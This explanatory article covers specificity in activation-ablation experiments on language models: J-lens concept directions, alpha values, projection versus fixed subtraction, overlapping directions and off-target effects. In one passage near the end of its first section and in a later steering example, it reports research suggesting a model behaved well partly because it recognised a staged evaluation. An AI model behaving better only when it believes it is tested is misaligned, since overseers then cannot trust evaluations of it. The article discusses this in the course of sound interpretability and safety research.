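# Specificity of activation ablation: gentle ablation and alpha sweeps in tests of concept suppression

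## What it means to suppress a concept inside a language model

Concept suppression is a technique in interpretability research, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. A researcher removes the trace of a chosen concept from a language model's internal activity while the model processes a text, then compares the result with an untouched run. This removal is called ablation. If the output changes, that is some evidence that the model was using the concept, even if the concept appears nowhere in the text. The strength of the evidence depends on specificity, the degree to which the ablation changed only the intended concept.

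Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ran many such experiments on the Claude models of their employer, Anthropic. They introduced a new way to find concepts inside a model and reported some of the most discussed results of removing them.

### Residual stream and concept directions

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token position it keeps a vector, usually several thousand numbers long, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds something to it. Before the first layer, the vector encodes little more than the token's identity. Between layers, it holds what the network has computed so far. After the last layer, a fixed matrix called the unembedding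 converts the vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and these scores are converted into probabilities for the next token. The vector's value at a given layer and position is called an activation.

A concept such as "spider" rarely has a number of its own in that vector. It spreads over many units, and a single unit usually takes part in several unrelated computations, so it works better to treat the concept as a direction. *J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer on the machine-learning site Hugging Face, describes an approximate regularity that holds in many experiments, in which adding the right vector to the activation strengthens the concept and subtracting it weakens the concept. The component of the activation along a concept direction then measures how strongly the concept is present.

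According to the superposition hypothesis, models represent more features than the residual stream has dimensions. A space can't have more mutually perpendicular directions than it has dimensions, so some concept directions must overlap, and removing one also removes a small part of the concepts it overlaps with.

### How the Jacobian lens finds a direction

An older method, the logit lens, applies the unembedding directly to an intermediate activation, as though the remaining layers did nothing. This works tolerably in late layers but often produces gibberish in earlier ones, because layers both add information and change the coordinates in which the network stores it. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for that change in coordinates.

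Its construction starts from a small nudge. Take the activation h(ℓ, t) at layer ℓ and position t and alter it slightly. The alteration travels through the remaining layers and shifts the final-layer residual stream at position t and at every later position t′. For small nudges the shift is proportional to the nudge, and the Jacobian, a matrix of partial derivatives, gives the proportions. Since these differ from text to text, Gurnee and colleagues average them:

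J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over prompts, positions t, and positions t′ ≥ t

The average is taken over about 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text resembling the model's original training data. The last step multiplies the averaged matrix J(ℓ) by the unembedding W. The product W·J(ℓ) has one row per vocabulary token. Each row is that token's J-lens vector at layer ℓ, the direction that, on average across contexts, makes the model more likely to output the token now or later. To read an activation h, one computes softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) · h)) and ranks the vocabulary by the result.

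A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general disposition to verbalize a concept with effects specific to that prompt, and averaging over prompts keeps mainly the general disposition. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues took the derivatives at the penultimate layer, because including the last one sometimes added noise to the readouts, and as few as ten prompts were enough to outperform the logit lens. But the average direction may differ from the one the model uses on a particular prompt, which can only be found by intervening on that prompt. Since each vector belongs to a single token, a word that the tokenizer splits, such as "photosynthesis", has no J-lens vector of its own, only one for a fragment like "phot".

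### The J-space and the workspace layers

The vocabulary contains more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so the J-lens vectors may add up to any activation, in many different ways. Saying that an activation "contains" some of them therefore means little without a restriction. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations that can be written as a sum of a few J-lens vectors (typically no more than 25) with nonnegative weights. An actual activation never lies exactly in this set. Its J-space component is the nearest point in the set, and this component accounts for at most about 10% of the variance in activations.

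The J-space carries persistent, abstract content only in a middle band of layers, called the workspace layers, which in Sonnet 4.5 runs from about 38% to about 92% of the model's depth. In earlier layers the readouts are mostly noise, and in later layers they follow the token that the model is about to output. Gurnee and colleagues drew these boundaries largely from statistics of the lens itself, and they concede that the early layers may hold content that the lens fails to resolve. In one check that didn't use the lens, they fed the model a blend of two country names in varying proportions. Early activations tracked the blend smoothly, but from about 38% of depth onwards the activations were close to those for one country or the other.

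Gurnee and colleagues take the name "workspace" from global workspace theory, a theory of conscious access in the brain, because a model can report what is in the J-space, change it on instruction, reason with it, and pass it to many different downstream computations. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), leading proponents of the theory, welcome many of the parallels, but they consider the sudden, all-or-none entry of content not yet fully demonstrated and point out that the model lacks the recurrent loops that sustain a workspace in the brain.

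### The spider prompt

Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 continues with "8". A person would answer in two steps, from webs to spider and from spider to eight, and the J-lens suggests that the model does too. "Spider" appears in the readouts at intermediate layers, though the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. *J-Space* reports a similar result for Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google with 34 layers. On a similar prompt, "spiders" enters the J-lens readout at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to layer 24, while "spider" appears in the logit lens readout only after layer 26.

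A word in a readout could still be a by-product that nothing downstream uses. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping concepts rather than ablating them. At every position, they measured how much of the activation lay along the "spider" vector and how much along the "ant" vector, exchanged the two amounts, and left the rest of the activation unchanged. The model's top answer changed from "8" to "6". Across 50 two-step prompts like this one, with replacements picked at random from the same category, the answer matching the replacement became the top answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

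A swap has the advantage over an ablation that it should produce a particular new answer, and a model has few ways to arrive at "6" by accident. Ablating "spider" should only stop the model from answering "8", which can happen for many other reasons.

### One result, three claims

Suppose, then, that a researcher ablates the "spider" direction on this prompt and the model no longer answers "8". (The case is hypothetical.) The headline would be that the model needed the concept "spider" to answer. Call this a suppression claim. It bundles together three statements:

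1. The ablation removed the concept.
2. The answer changed because the concept was gone.
3. Little else changed.

Each of them can be false while the headline stays the same.

The ablation removes the component along one vector, the one for the token "spider". Related tokens such as "spiders" have their own vectors, and most of what a model encodes about a concept lies outside the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues measured this by building a second representation of each hidden intermediate without the lens, averaging activations over prompts that imply the same thing in different words. Only about 10–15% of that representation's variance fell within the J-space. Swapping this part redirected the answer on 61% of 90 two-step prompts, but swapping the remainder still did so on 28%. A model could therefore lose the "spider" vector and keep a usable representation of spiders, while "8" disappears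 for an unrelated reason, such as damage to the step that retrieves the number.

Asking the ablated model which animal spins webs is a poor test of whether the concept "spider" has been removed. The J-lens vector for "spider" is by construction the direction that promotes the word "spider", so ablating it can prevent the model from producing the word without affecting the concept. A better test is a question that depends on the concept but has a different answer, such as which class of animals the web-spinner belongs to. If the ablated model still answers "arachnids", it has probably retained the concept.

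The second statement can fail even when the first holds. The "spider" vector may overlap with the vector for "8", because the two words often appear together. Ablating "spider" would then subtract some "8" directly, which would hurt the answer even if the model had never used the idea of a spider to reach it. Gurnee and colleagues recognized the same problem with their swaps, since exchanging "spider" for "ant" might add some "6" directly. To check for this, they compared the layers in which different swaps took effect. A swap that works by adding the answer directly should take effect in the same layers as a swap of the answer itself. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This is good evidence that the successful swaps, as a group, acted on a real intermediate step. It doesn't automatically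 apply to ablating another concept, whose vector may overlap far more with the answer's.

A more general reason for caution is that the lens selects directions for their average effect on output, so removing one should disturb the output somewhat, whatever role the concept plays in the task. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the J-space as a whole, they exempted the ten most likely next tokens in the unmodified run, so that they would not confuse preventing the model from saying a word with removing the concept from its processing.

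The third statement fails when the ablation removes much else along with "spider", such as the concept of legs or the ability to chain two facts together. In an extreme case, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position, and accuracy on the two-step prompts fell to nearly zero when they did this over the widest range of layers. The answer "8" would presumably vanish too, but its loss wouldn't be evidence about "spider" in particular, because the other active concepts were removed at the same time. Running the "spider" ablation on prompts that don't involve spiders can reveal milder damage. For example, the model should still answer that a dog has four legs.

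Researchers often measure how much an ablation changed with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the model's output probabilities before and after. With P(x) for the probability of token x in the unmodified run and Q(x) for its probability in the ablated one, it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x) / Q(x))

summed over the vocabulary. It equals zero when the two runs agree exactly and grows as the ablated run withdraws probability from tokens that the unmodified run favoured. The number has no sign of good or bad attached. Gurnee and colleagues read a large divergence on two-step prompts as success: ablating the J-lens vector for the hidden intermediate moved the output about twice as far as ablating the corresponding logit-lens vector, which they take to mean that the J-lens had found the more causally important direction. On a paragraph about something else, the same large divergence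 would count as an off-target effect, a change other than the loss of the intended concept.

The divergence also doesn't show where the probability went, which can be seen only in the actual outputs. If the unmodified run gives "8" practically all the probability and the ablated run gives it 5%, D is about −ln 0.05, or 3.0, whether the other 95% has moved to "4" or to a comma. With "4", the model looks like it is guessing how many legs an unspecified animal has, while with a comma it looks like it has stopped answering the question.

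The second and third statements are closely related, because finding that little else changed is the best support for blaming the missing concept. But one can be true without the other. An ablation might barely affect unrelated text and yet change the answer "8" through a slight overlap between two vectors. Or the answer might change because the spider concept is gone, even though the ablation also removed a good deal more. The second case supports the claim about this one answer, but the ablated model then doesn't show how the original would behave without the concept.

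A mistake about the spider example would matter little, because anyone can check how many legs a spider has and the two steps of the reasoning are known in advance. Safety researchers use the same kind of evidence to establish what a model took into account without writing it down, in cases where the answer is harder to check and the steps are not known in advance. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the company's own summary of the research, infers from one ablation that a model's good conduct in a staged scenario may have depended partly on its recognizing the staging. That test has no expected answer, like the "6" in the spider example, to confirm that the intervention acted on the intended step. The model might misbehave because it no longer represents the scenario as staged, or because the ablation has damaged its grasp of consequences. An auditor who confused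 the two would form a false belief about the unmodified model.

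## How ablation works and what alpha controls

How much damage an ablation is likely to do depends partly on how much it removes. For a single concept direction, that amount follows from a short formula. Let h be the activation and v the concept direction, scaled to length 1 (a unit vector). Their dot product v·h, the sum of the products of matching entries, is the component of h along v. The ablated activation is

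h′ = h − α(v·h)v

where α (alpha) is the fraction of the component that the ablation removes. The part of h perpendicular to v stays the same whatever α is.

Real activations have thousands of entries, but this example uses three. If v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h = (2, 6, 3), the component of h along v is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 6 = 6, so full removal subtracts 6v, or (3.6, 4.8, 0), from h.

| α | Subtracted from h | h′ | Component along v | Length of h′ |
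|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 0) | (2, 6, 3) | 6 | 7.0 |
| 0.5 | (1.8, 2.4, 0) | (0.2, 3.6, 3) | 3 | 4.7 |
| 1 | (3.6, 4.8, 0) | (−1.6, 1.2, 3) | 0 | 3.6 |
| 2 | (7.2, 9.6, 0) | (−5.2, −3.6, 3) | −6 | 7.0 |

At α = 1, any later part of the network that reads only this direction receives zero. At α = 2, the component along this direction has its original size but the opposite sign. The activation's length is therefore the same as before ablation, so a check on length alone would miss the change. If v is the J-lens vector for "spider", a negative component makes the word less likely than if spiders had never come up. A changed answer at α = 2 may come from this push against the concept, so the evidence for a suppression claim has to come from values between 0 and 1.

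The formula assumes a unit vector, and J-lens vectors don't generally have length 1. For other lengths, one divides the subtracted term by v·v. Skipping that step multiplies α by the squared length, so with a vector of length 2, an intended α of 0.5 acts like an α of 2.

The size of the change is α times |v·h|, so it depends on the size of the component as well as on α. The component in the example above is unusually large, because v and h have a cosine of 6/7, or about 0.86. With a cosine of 0.1, full ablation would remove only 1% of the activation's squared length. Gurnee and colleagues call the average cosine between the residual stream and a concept's J-lens vector the concept's workspace loading, and they found that it predicted well whether swapping the concept would change the answer. Country names had the highest loading and number words the lowest. If ablating a number word at α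 = 1 doesn't change the output, that is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the number, because there was hardly any component to remove.

### Subtracting a fixed amount

A simpler intervention subtracts the same vector everywhere:

h′ = h − βv

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses "ablation" both for steering with a negative coefficient and for projecting out the component along the steering direction, so readers can't tell from the word alone which method is meant.

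Projection and fixed subtraction can give very different results. If the component along v is 10, 6 and 0 at three token positions, projection with α = 1 leaves zero at all of them. Fixed subtraction with β = 6 leaves 4, 0 and −6, so 40% of the concept remains at the first position, and the third is pushed below zero even though the concept was absent there. Raising β to 10 would clear the first position but push the other two to −4 and −10. No single β removes the concept exactly everywhere, because the right amount varies across positions and layers.

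The position with −6 is the most troublesome for a suppression claim because nothing there represented spiders, so any change there can't come from losing the concept. The J-lens score for a token is roughly the dot product of the activation with that token's vector. Subtracting βv therefore lowers the score for "spider" by the same amount at every position, relevant or not, and also lowers the scores of tokens whose vectors overlap with v.

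Where the component along v is negative, say −2, full ablation by projection adds 2v to bring it up to zero. Someone who takes a negative component to mean that the concept is absent may prefer to remove only positive components.

Fixed steps are useful because they work in both directions and their size is known in advance. For example, Gurnee and colleagues scored transcripts from an earlier study that had steered Claude Opus 4.6 at strengths of −0.1, 0 and +0.1 along a direction for awareness of being evaluated. The direction came from pairs of prompts that framed the same content as a test or as an ordinary conversation. A J-lens score for evaluation awareness rose with the strength on all six evaluation suites. This is good evidence that the direction and the score measure something related, but it doesn't show what fraction of the awareness a strength of −0.1 removed. At some positions,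 that strength may have pushed the component along the direction past zero.

### Replacing the component with an average

Zero is a convenient target, but it isn't necessarily what the model's activations look like when a concept is absent. If the component along v averages 2 in text that has nothing to do with spiders, then setting it to zero puts the model in an unusual state. The alternative is to move the component towards that average, m:

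h′ = h − α(v·h − m)v

With v·h = 6 and m = 2, α = 1 leaves a component of 2 and α = 0.5 leaves 4.

Choosing the text that supplies the average is difficult. An average over passages about spiders would preserve the concept. Prompts with the same wording about other animals are better, because their average preserves what they share with the spider prompt, such as the information that a number is expected. But it may also preserve some of what the researcher wants to remove. Ablating to zero is easier to reproduce because it doesn't require choosing a text.

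Gurnee and colleagues make a related correction when they build concept vectors from prompts like "Tell me about [concept]". They subtract the average activation over 100 other concepts, which removes what all such prompts have in common.

### Several overlapping directions

Most published ablations remove more than one direction, and the single-vector formula doesn't extend simply to directions that overlap. For example, suppose two unit vectors v1 and v2, perhaps for "spider" and "spiders", have a cosine of 0.8 (a made-up number), and the activation is h = v1.

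The obvious procedure is to compute each component and subtract both. The components are v1·h = 1 and v2·h = 0.8, so

h′ = v1 − 1·v1 − 0.8·v2 = −0.8·v2

The ablation was supposed to remove both directions completely, but it changed the component along v2 from +0.8 to −0.8. This is the same as ablating v2 with α = 2, although the researcher set α to 1. This happened because the two vectors share most of their content, and the procedure subtracted the shared part twice.

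Separate subtraction acts like α = 1.8 on the direction the vectors share, v1 + v2, and like α = 0.2 on the direction that distinguishes them, v1 − v2. Adding more vectors increases the overshoot. For k unit vectors with pairwise cosine c, the effective α along their sum is 1 + (k − 1)c. With ten vectors and a cosine of 0.8, the effective α is 8.2, so a component of 1 becomes −7.2.

Subtracting the components one at a time, recomputing each one first, is better, but the result depends on the order. Starting with v1 leaves nothing, while starting with v2 leaves 0.64·v1 − 0.8·v2, which has length 0.48 and still has a component of −0.29 along v2.

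The clean solution is to remove the joint span, meaning everything that one can build from v1 and v2 together. Put the vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix V, and let V† be its pseudoinverse, a generalization of the matrix inverse that also exists for matrices that aren't square. Then

h′ = h − αVV†h

With α = 1 and h = v1, this leaves zero, as it should. With α = 0.5, it halves everything in the plane of v1 and v2 and reverses nothing. The coordinates of h, given by V†h, are the amounts of v1 and v2 that add up to h's part in that plane. For h = v1, the coordinates are 1 and 0, whereas the components were 1 and 0.8. The two agree only when the vectors are perpendicular. *J-Space* explains that the J-lens method uses a pseudoinverse to read its coordinates for this reason.

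Joint projection also has a drawback, because it removes the difference between "spider" and "spiders" as thoroughly as it removes what they share. Each additional independent vector removes another full dimension of the activation.

It isn't entirely clear which procedure Gurnee and colleagues used to suppress the J-space as a whole. They write that they set the activation's projection "onto each" of the ten most active J-lens vectors to zero. Taken literally, this describes joint projection, because separate subtraction generally doesn't leave the projections at zero. Their formal definition of the J-space component also uses projection onto a joint span. But someone might describe ten separate subtractions in the same words. They describe their released code as an implementation of the lens's training and inference, accompanied by their prompts, but they don't mention an ablation routine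 that would settle the question.

The method of choosing vectors also matters, because ranking J-lens vectors by their dot product with the activation tends to select several versions of the same concept. Gurnee and colleagues note that a sparse decomposition, which selects a few vectors that together reconstruct the activation, typically gives a less redundant set. Ten vectors chosen by dot product could represent only two or three concepts, and subtracting vectors separately overshoots most when they are near-duplicates.

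### The same letter in steering and swapping

Gurnee and colleagues also use α for other quantities, so their values need translating. In their steering formula, h + αv, α is the amount added, or −β in the notation above, and no fixed value corresponds to complete removal. In the experiment blending two country names, α is the proportion of one name in the input.

In Gurnee and colleagues' swaps, the method adds α times the change that exchanging the two coordinates would make. If the activation contains one unit of the source concept and none of the target, α = 1 turns the coordinates (1, 0) into (0, 1). At α = 2, which they call double strength, the coordinates become (−1, 2). The target is then twice as strong as the source was, and the source has changed sign, much as it would in an ablation with α = 2. *Jacobian Lens Playground*, an independent demonstration for open models, also swaps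 pseudoinverse coordinates.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the same swap would work for different questions. For example, replacing "France" with "China" should change the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. They used 16 question templates about countries, months, animals and number words, with 12 swaps for each template. At α = 1, the model's top answer fitted the replacement in 76 of 192 trials, including 42 of the 48 with countries and none of the 48 with numbers. Doubling α to 2 raised the total to 101.

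They suggest that the ordinary swap often moves the activation in the right direction but not far enough, which fits their observation that the new answer had often risen in the ranking without reaching the top. But doubling also pushes against the original concept, which may explain some of the 25 additional successes. The higher figure is therefore weaker evidence that the swap cleanly replaces one concept with another.

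### What makes an ablation strong

The strength of an ablation is hard to judge from a reported α without also knowing the number of directions ablated, the layers and the token positions. Gurnee and colleagues' light, medium and heavy ablations of the J-space, for example, differ only in the range of layers they cover.

Small ablations add up most quickly across layers, because whatever an ablation leaves in the residual stream at one layer carries over to the next. If no layer rewrites the component and the direction stays the same throughout, n successive ablations leave (1 − α)ⁿ of the original component. Ten ablations at α = 0.2, each of which looks mild on its own, therefore leave 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. To remove half in total over the same ten layers, α would have to be about 0.067.

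Gurnee and colleagues report results at 25 evenly spaced layers, 14 of which fall within Sonnet 4.5's workspace range. Under the same assumptions, an ablation with α = 0.2 at only those 14 layers would leave 4%, and one at only the five layers between 38% and 54% of depth would leave 33%.

Fixed subtraction accumulates across layers differently from projection. If the component starts at 4, subtracting 1 at each of ten layers takes it to −6, whereas projection with α = 0.2 at each layer takes it to 0.43. Repeated projection with α between 0 and 1 can't push the component past zero, provided the direction stays the same. An α above 1 reverses the component's sign. Two successive ablations with α = 2 therefore reverse the component and then restore it, so the final activation can look unchanged even though the layer between them received the reversed component.

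Neither assumption holds exactly in a real model. Later layers can write the concept back, and a token's J-lens vector differs from layer to layer. If the direction changes between layers, the next ablation misses part of what remains of the original component and removes some of what the previous ablation left intact. This is also why ablating extra layers matters at α = 1. With a fixed direction and no rewriting, the first full ablation would remove the whole component, and later ablations would have no effect.

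The effect of ablation can also depend on when the component is removed, not just on how much remains at the end. A single ablation with α = 0.89 at the tenth layer would leave the same 11% as ten steps of 0.2, but the first nine layers would have used the intact concept. With gradual ablation, the component has already fallen to 33% after five steps, so a computation that needs the concept in an early layer may fail even though it would succeed with the single ablation.

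The choice of layers can reverse an effect. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 sentences that implied a concept without naming it, such as one about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, which implies France. They then asked the model to name either that country or a different one. Across 63 such items, ablating the implied concept's vector in the late workspace layers (75% to 92% of depth) made the model less likely to produce the name under both instructions. Ablating it in the early workspace layers (38% to 54%) had almost no effect when the model was asked to produce the name, but made the model about five times as likely to produce the name when asked to avoid it. A perturbation of equal size along another concept's vector had a much smaller effect on avoidance.

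Gurnee and colleagues infer that the model uses the early representation to keep itself from saying the word. The late-layer result may only show that the word had become harder to say. So the layer range partly determines which use of a concept an experiment tests, not just how strong the ablation is.

The effects of ablation don't multiply in this way across token positions, because each position has its own residual stream. Positions interact through attention, which copies information from earlier positions to later ones. If an ablation covers only the last position, attention can still bring in the concept from earlier in the prompt. If it covers every position, it also alters those where the concept served an unrelated purpose.

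Reports should therefore state the positions exactly. Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-lens with older lenses and found that ablating J-lens vectors moved the output about twice as far, but it is unclear which positions they ablated. In the running text, they describe ablating at the position where they read the lens, but in the caption of the results chart, they describe ablating at all positions, except for the poetry prompts. The comparison is still fair if all the lenses received the same treatment, but the size of the effect is hard to interpret without this information.

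### Gentle ablation

As a working definition, an ablation is gentle if it keeps α below 1 and uses as few directions, layers and positions as the test allows. Gurnee and colleagues don't use the term. Gentleness depends on the ablation's combined effect, so α = 0.2 at ten layers hardly qualifies. It also depends on the test, because an ablation too weak to affect the answer even if the model depended on the concept would be harmless but useless as a test.

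In *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024) asked whether multiplying a few activation vectors by scalars could correct a model that continues "Rome is in" with "France". Partial ablation also multiplies by a scalar, 1 − α, but only scales the component along v. Stoehr and colleagues required a successful intervention to swap the correct and incorrect tokens, in both directions, while leaving other tokens unaffected and changing few activations. The limit on how many activations change resembles gentleness, since both restrict what the researcher does to the model. Leaving other tokens unaffected is a condition on the outcome, and a gentle ablation can still fail it.

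One argument for gentle ablation is that the J-lens is built from the effects of small changes to activations. The larger the change, the less reason we have to expect the J-lens vectors to describe its effect.

The main argument against using a low α is that a partial reduction may do nothing. In the experiment with blended country names, activations in the workspace layers switched from one country to the other at a threshold. If the model treats a weakened concept similarly, removing 30% of it early on might leave the later layers almost unchanged. This is a conjecture, since the experiment varied the input and didn't ablate anything. Still, the possibility makes a null result at low α weak evidence that the model doesn't use the concept.

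Lowering α also doesn't fix a badly chosen direction. If the vector for "spider" partly encodes the number eight, an ablation with α = 0.1 removes a tenth of the component along that vector, and what it removes contains "spider" and "eight" in the same proportions as in a full ablation.

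## What else is removed along with the concept

The vector for "spider" may partly encode the number eight because J-lens vectors overlap. How much an overlap matters follows from the ablation formula. Let v be the direction that a researcher ablates and w the direction of some other concept, both of length 1. Call w·h the reading of the second concept, since it is what a later layer receives if it looks for that concept along w. Taking the dot product of w with the ablated activation gives

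w·h′ = w·h − α(v·h)(v·w)

so the reading changes by −α(v·h)(v·w). For any α above 0, it stays the same only if the activation has no component along v or the two directions are perpendicular.

Ablation can weaken the second concept even when the targeted concept is absent. Suppose that v and w have a cosine of 0.6 and that h = 2w, so the activation contains only the second concept. The component along v is still 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. Full ablation subtracts 1.2v, which lowers the reading of w by 1.2 × 0.6 = 0.72, from 2 to 1.28, a 36% reduction. A researcher who sees the component along v fall from 1.2 to zero may wrongly conclude that the ablation suppressed a moderately active target concept.

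In this case, the fraction lost is α times the squared cosine. Full ablation removes 1% of the bystander's reading at a cosine of 0.1, 9% at 0.3, and 81% at 0.9. A few close neighbours therefore matter much more than many distant ones.

If the cosine between the two concepts' directions is negative, ablating the first raises the second's reading. With h = 3v and a cosine of −0.2, the second concept's reading rises from −0.6 to 0. A word that the targeted concept had been suppressing can then become more likely in the output, even though the model never represented that word.

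A drop in a reading isn't always damage, though. Suppose the activation is 10v + w and the cosine between v and w is 0.1. The reading of w is 2, but half of it comes from the overlap with v. Full ablation lowers the reading to 0.99. If v's concept had been absent to begin with, the reading would have been 1, so almost all of the drop is expected from removing the concept, and only the last 0.01 is an off-target effect. The J-lens readout can't separate these two parts because it shows only the total.

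### How much the directions overlap

Crowding alone produces little overlap between any two directions. If many vectors spread evenly over r dimensions, the typical cosine between two of them is about 1/√r. In 4,096 dimensions that is about 0.016, so ablating one concept's vector would reduce the reading of another concept by about 0.02%. But J-lens vectors don't spread evenly at every layer. Gurnee and colleagues measured how many dimensions it takes to capture most of the variation among them, and found that before the workspace layers the vectors occupy only a small part of the residual stream. The number of dimensions rises sharply where the workspace begins, but is still lower in the first half of the workspace than in the second. If the vectors occupied only 100 dimensions (a made-up figure), the typical cosine would be 0.1 and the loss 1%.

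Concepts with related meanings overlap much more. *JLence*, an independent reproduction of the J-lens experiments on small open models, swapped "France" for "China" in a middle band of layers. As a control, it applied the same swap to a question about Germany, whose answer should have stayed "Berlin". In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the probability of "Berlin" fell from 0.48 to 0.008. In the larger Qwen2.5-7B, the answer stayed "Berlin", and "Beijing" had a probability of only about 0.005. In Gemma-2-9b, the swap changed the top answer from "Berlin" (probability 0.58) to "Beijing" (0.72).

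*JLence* attributes the failures to correlated directions for European countries, and simple arithmetic shows how this could happen. Suppose an activation contains one unit of "Germany", whose vector has cosine c with "France", and "China" is perpendicular to both. The swap replaces c units of France with c units of China, and the Germany reading falls from 1 to 1 − c². If c exceeds about 0.62, the China reading is higher. This is a personal project without peer review, and measuring the cosines would be a more direct test. Still, general damage to the model would be unlikely to produce "Beijing" in particular. Ablating "France" would also reduce the Germany reading by c², but a researcher could more easily miss the error because it wouldn't produce a wrong answer as recognizable as "Beijing".

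The concept and the answer to the question can overlap in the same way. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, written at Anthropic's request, considers the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". Perhaps the vector for "Paris" is roughly a general French component plus a component for capital cities, and the vector for "France" is the same French component plus one for countries. If these components are perpendicular and equally long, the two vectors have a cosine of 0.5, and ablating "France" from an activation that contains only "Paris" lowers the "Paris" reading by a quarter. The model would then assign "Paris" a lower probability even if it had never used France as an intermediate step.

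The review considers this account unlikely to explain the swap results in Claude, because swapping the intermediate concept takes effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer. But in its own replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, the two swaps worked about equally well on some prompts, as expected if a shared component were responsible. The layer difference found in Sonnet 4.5 therefore can't be assumed for another model, or for a single prompt, without repeating the test there.

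A J-lens vector can also contain error because it is computed by averaging Jacobians over ordinary text. The review calls this a crude method that will give noisy directions even for concepts the lens can reach. According to the review, this noise is likely to matter more for interventions than for reading. The error only slightly distorts a score when a researcher reads the lens, but an ablation subtracts it along with the concept.

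For example, suppose the vector is v = 0.8g + 0.6e, where g is the direction the model uses for the concept and e is a perpendicular error. If the activation is 5g, its component along v is 4, and full ablation leaves 1.8g − 2.4e. The error introduced by the ablation is now larger than what remains of the concept. Raising α to about 1.56 removes g entirely but makes the error component −3.75. Any concept whose direction overlaps with e will change as a result, even if it is unrelated to the vector's label.

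### Related concepts load together

How often an ablation affects a concept's close neighbours depends on which concepts are active at the same time. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 comma-separated word lists and read the J-lens at each comma. After the word "shark", the readout already contained "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". After eight animals, animal names dominated the readout, including some the model had not yet read.

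They then compared 80-word lists from one category with lists of unrelated words. A word counted as present if it reached the top 25 of the readout at any workspace layer. In the unrelated lists, only about six of the words read so far were present at any comma, and this number stayed flat as the list grew. In the related lists, nearly all 80 words were present within the first few items. This is possible because the criterion is generous, with 25 places at each of 14 workspace layers, or 350 places. At a single layer, only one or two words from an unrelated list were present at a time.

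When a list switched from eight animals to colours, a single colour displaced most of the animals from the readout. In lists made of four 20-word blocks, each from a different category, words stayed in the readout long after the model had read them but disappeared within a few words of a new category. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model represents the shared category through the J-lens vectors of its members, rather than remembering 80 separate items.

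This result has two possible explanations. The activation may contain only shark content, which raises the readings of "whale" and "fish" because their vectors overlap with the "shark" vector. Or the model may also add separate whale and fish content. The readout looks similar in both cases, but ablation would distinguish them. If the activation contains only shark content, fully ablating "shark" reduces the reading of "whale" to zero at that layer. If it also contains b units of whale, a reading of b(1 − c²) remains, where c is the cosine between the two vectors. The list experiment involved no ablation, so it shows that related concepts appear together but not why.

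A changed answer is not enough to show that an ablation suppressed "shark". Suppose a model stops mentioning the sea after the ablation. Its mention of the sea may have depended on "shark", or the ablation may have weakened "ocean" directly. A question that depends on sharks but not on the sea, such as one about cartilage, would help distinguish these explanations.

The problem extends beyond J-lens vectors. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) examined individual units in Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google. For each of four parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, they took the 80 units with the highest average activation. About 38% of these units appeared in all four lists. They repeated the measurement on a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a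 large dictionary. With about 16,000 features, the overlap fell to about 18%. A larger dictionary reduced it further but did not eliminate it.

### Choosing which directions to remove

Ranking J-lens vectors by their dot product with the activation tends to pick several versions of one concept, because vectors that point in similar directions raise each other's readings. For example, an activation might consist of three units of "shark" and two of "Tuesday". If "whale" has a cosine of 0.8 with "shark", and "Tuesday" is perpendicular to both, the readings are 3 for "shark", 2.4 for "whale" and 2 for "Tuesday". The top two are then "shark" and "whale", although the activation contains "Tuesday" and no "whale".

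A sparse decomposition avoids this duplication. Gurnee and colleagues compute it with gradient pursuit, which adds vectors one at a time and adjusts their weights as it goes. It would add "shark" first. Subtracting the three units of "shark" leaves a reading of zero for "whale" and 2 for "Tuesday", so it would add "Tuesday" next. These two vectors reproduce the activation exactly.

The two methods therefore remove different things even with the same number of vectors. Projecting out "shark" and "whale" together leaves "Tuesday" untouched, but it would also delete anything else that lies along the difference between sharks and whales. Projecting out "shark" and "Tuesday" removes both concepts that were present. The second choice is less redundant but not necessarily gentler, because losing ten distinct concepts is usually worse than losing ten variants of one. A report that gives only the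 number of directions doesn't show which kind of loss occurred.

Sparse decomposition has its own weakness, because overlapping vectors can build the same activation in several ways. Suppose that "cat" and "dog" are perpendicular, that "pet" has a cosine of 0.7 with each, and that the activation is one unit of "cat" plus one of "dog". The reading of "pet" is 1.4, while "cat" and "dog" each read 1, so a procedure that starts with the largest reading picks "pet". After it subtracts 1.4 units of "pet", the readings of "cat" and "dog" fall to 0.02. Ablating "pet" alone would remove 98% of the activation's squared length, and this would be reported as removing one concept. We can't tell from these readings whether the model represented pets or a cat and a dog.

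Gurnee and colleagues used the decomposition to trace how Sonnet 4.5 computes (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. It selected vectors for "26", "29" and the fragment "twent" as well as "21", the correct result of the first step. They explain that the procedure can select a close but wrong vector while a concept is still forming, then the right one a few layers later. An ablation that removes the vectors selected at each layer would then remove the wrong number first.

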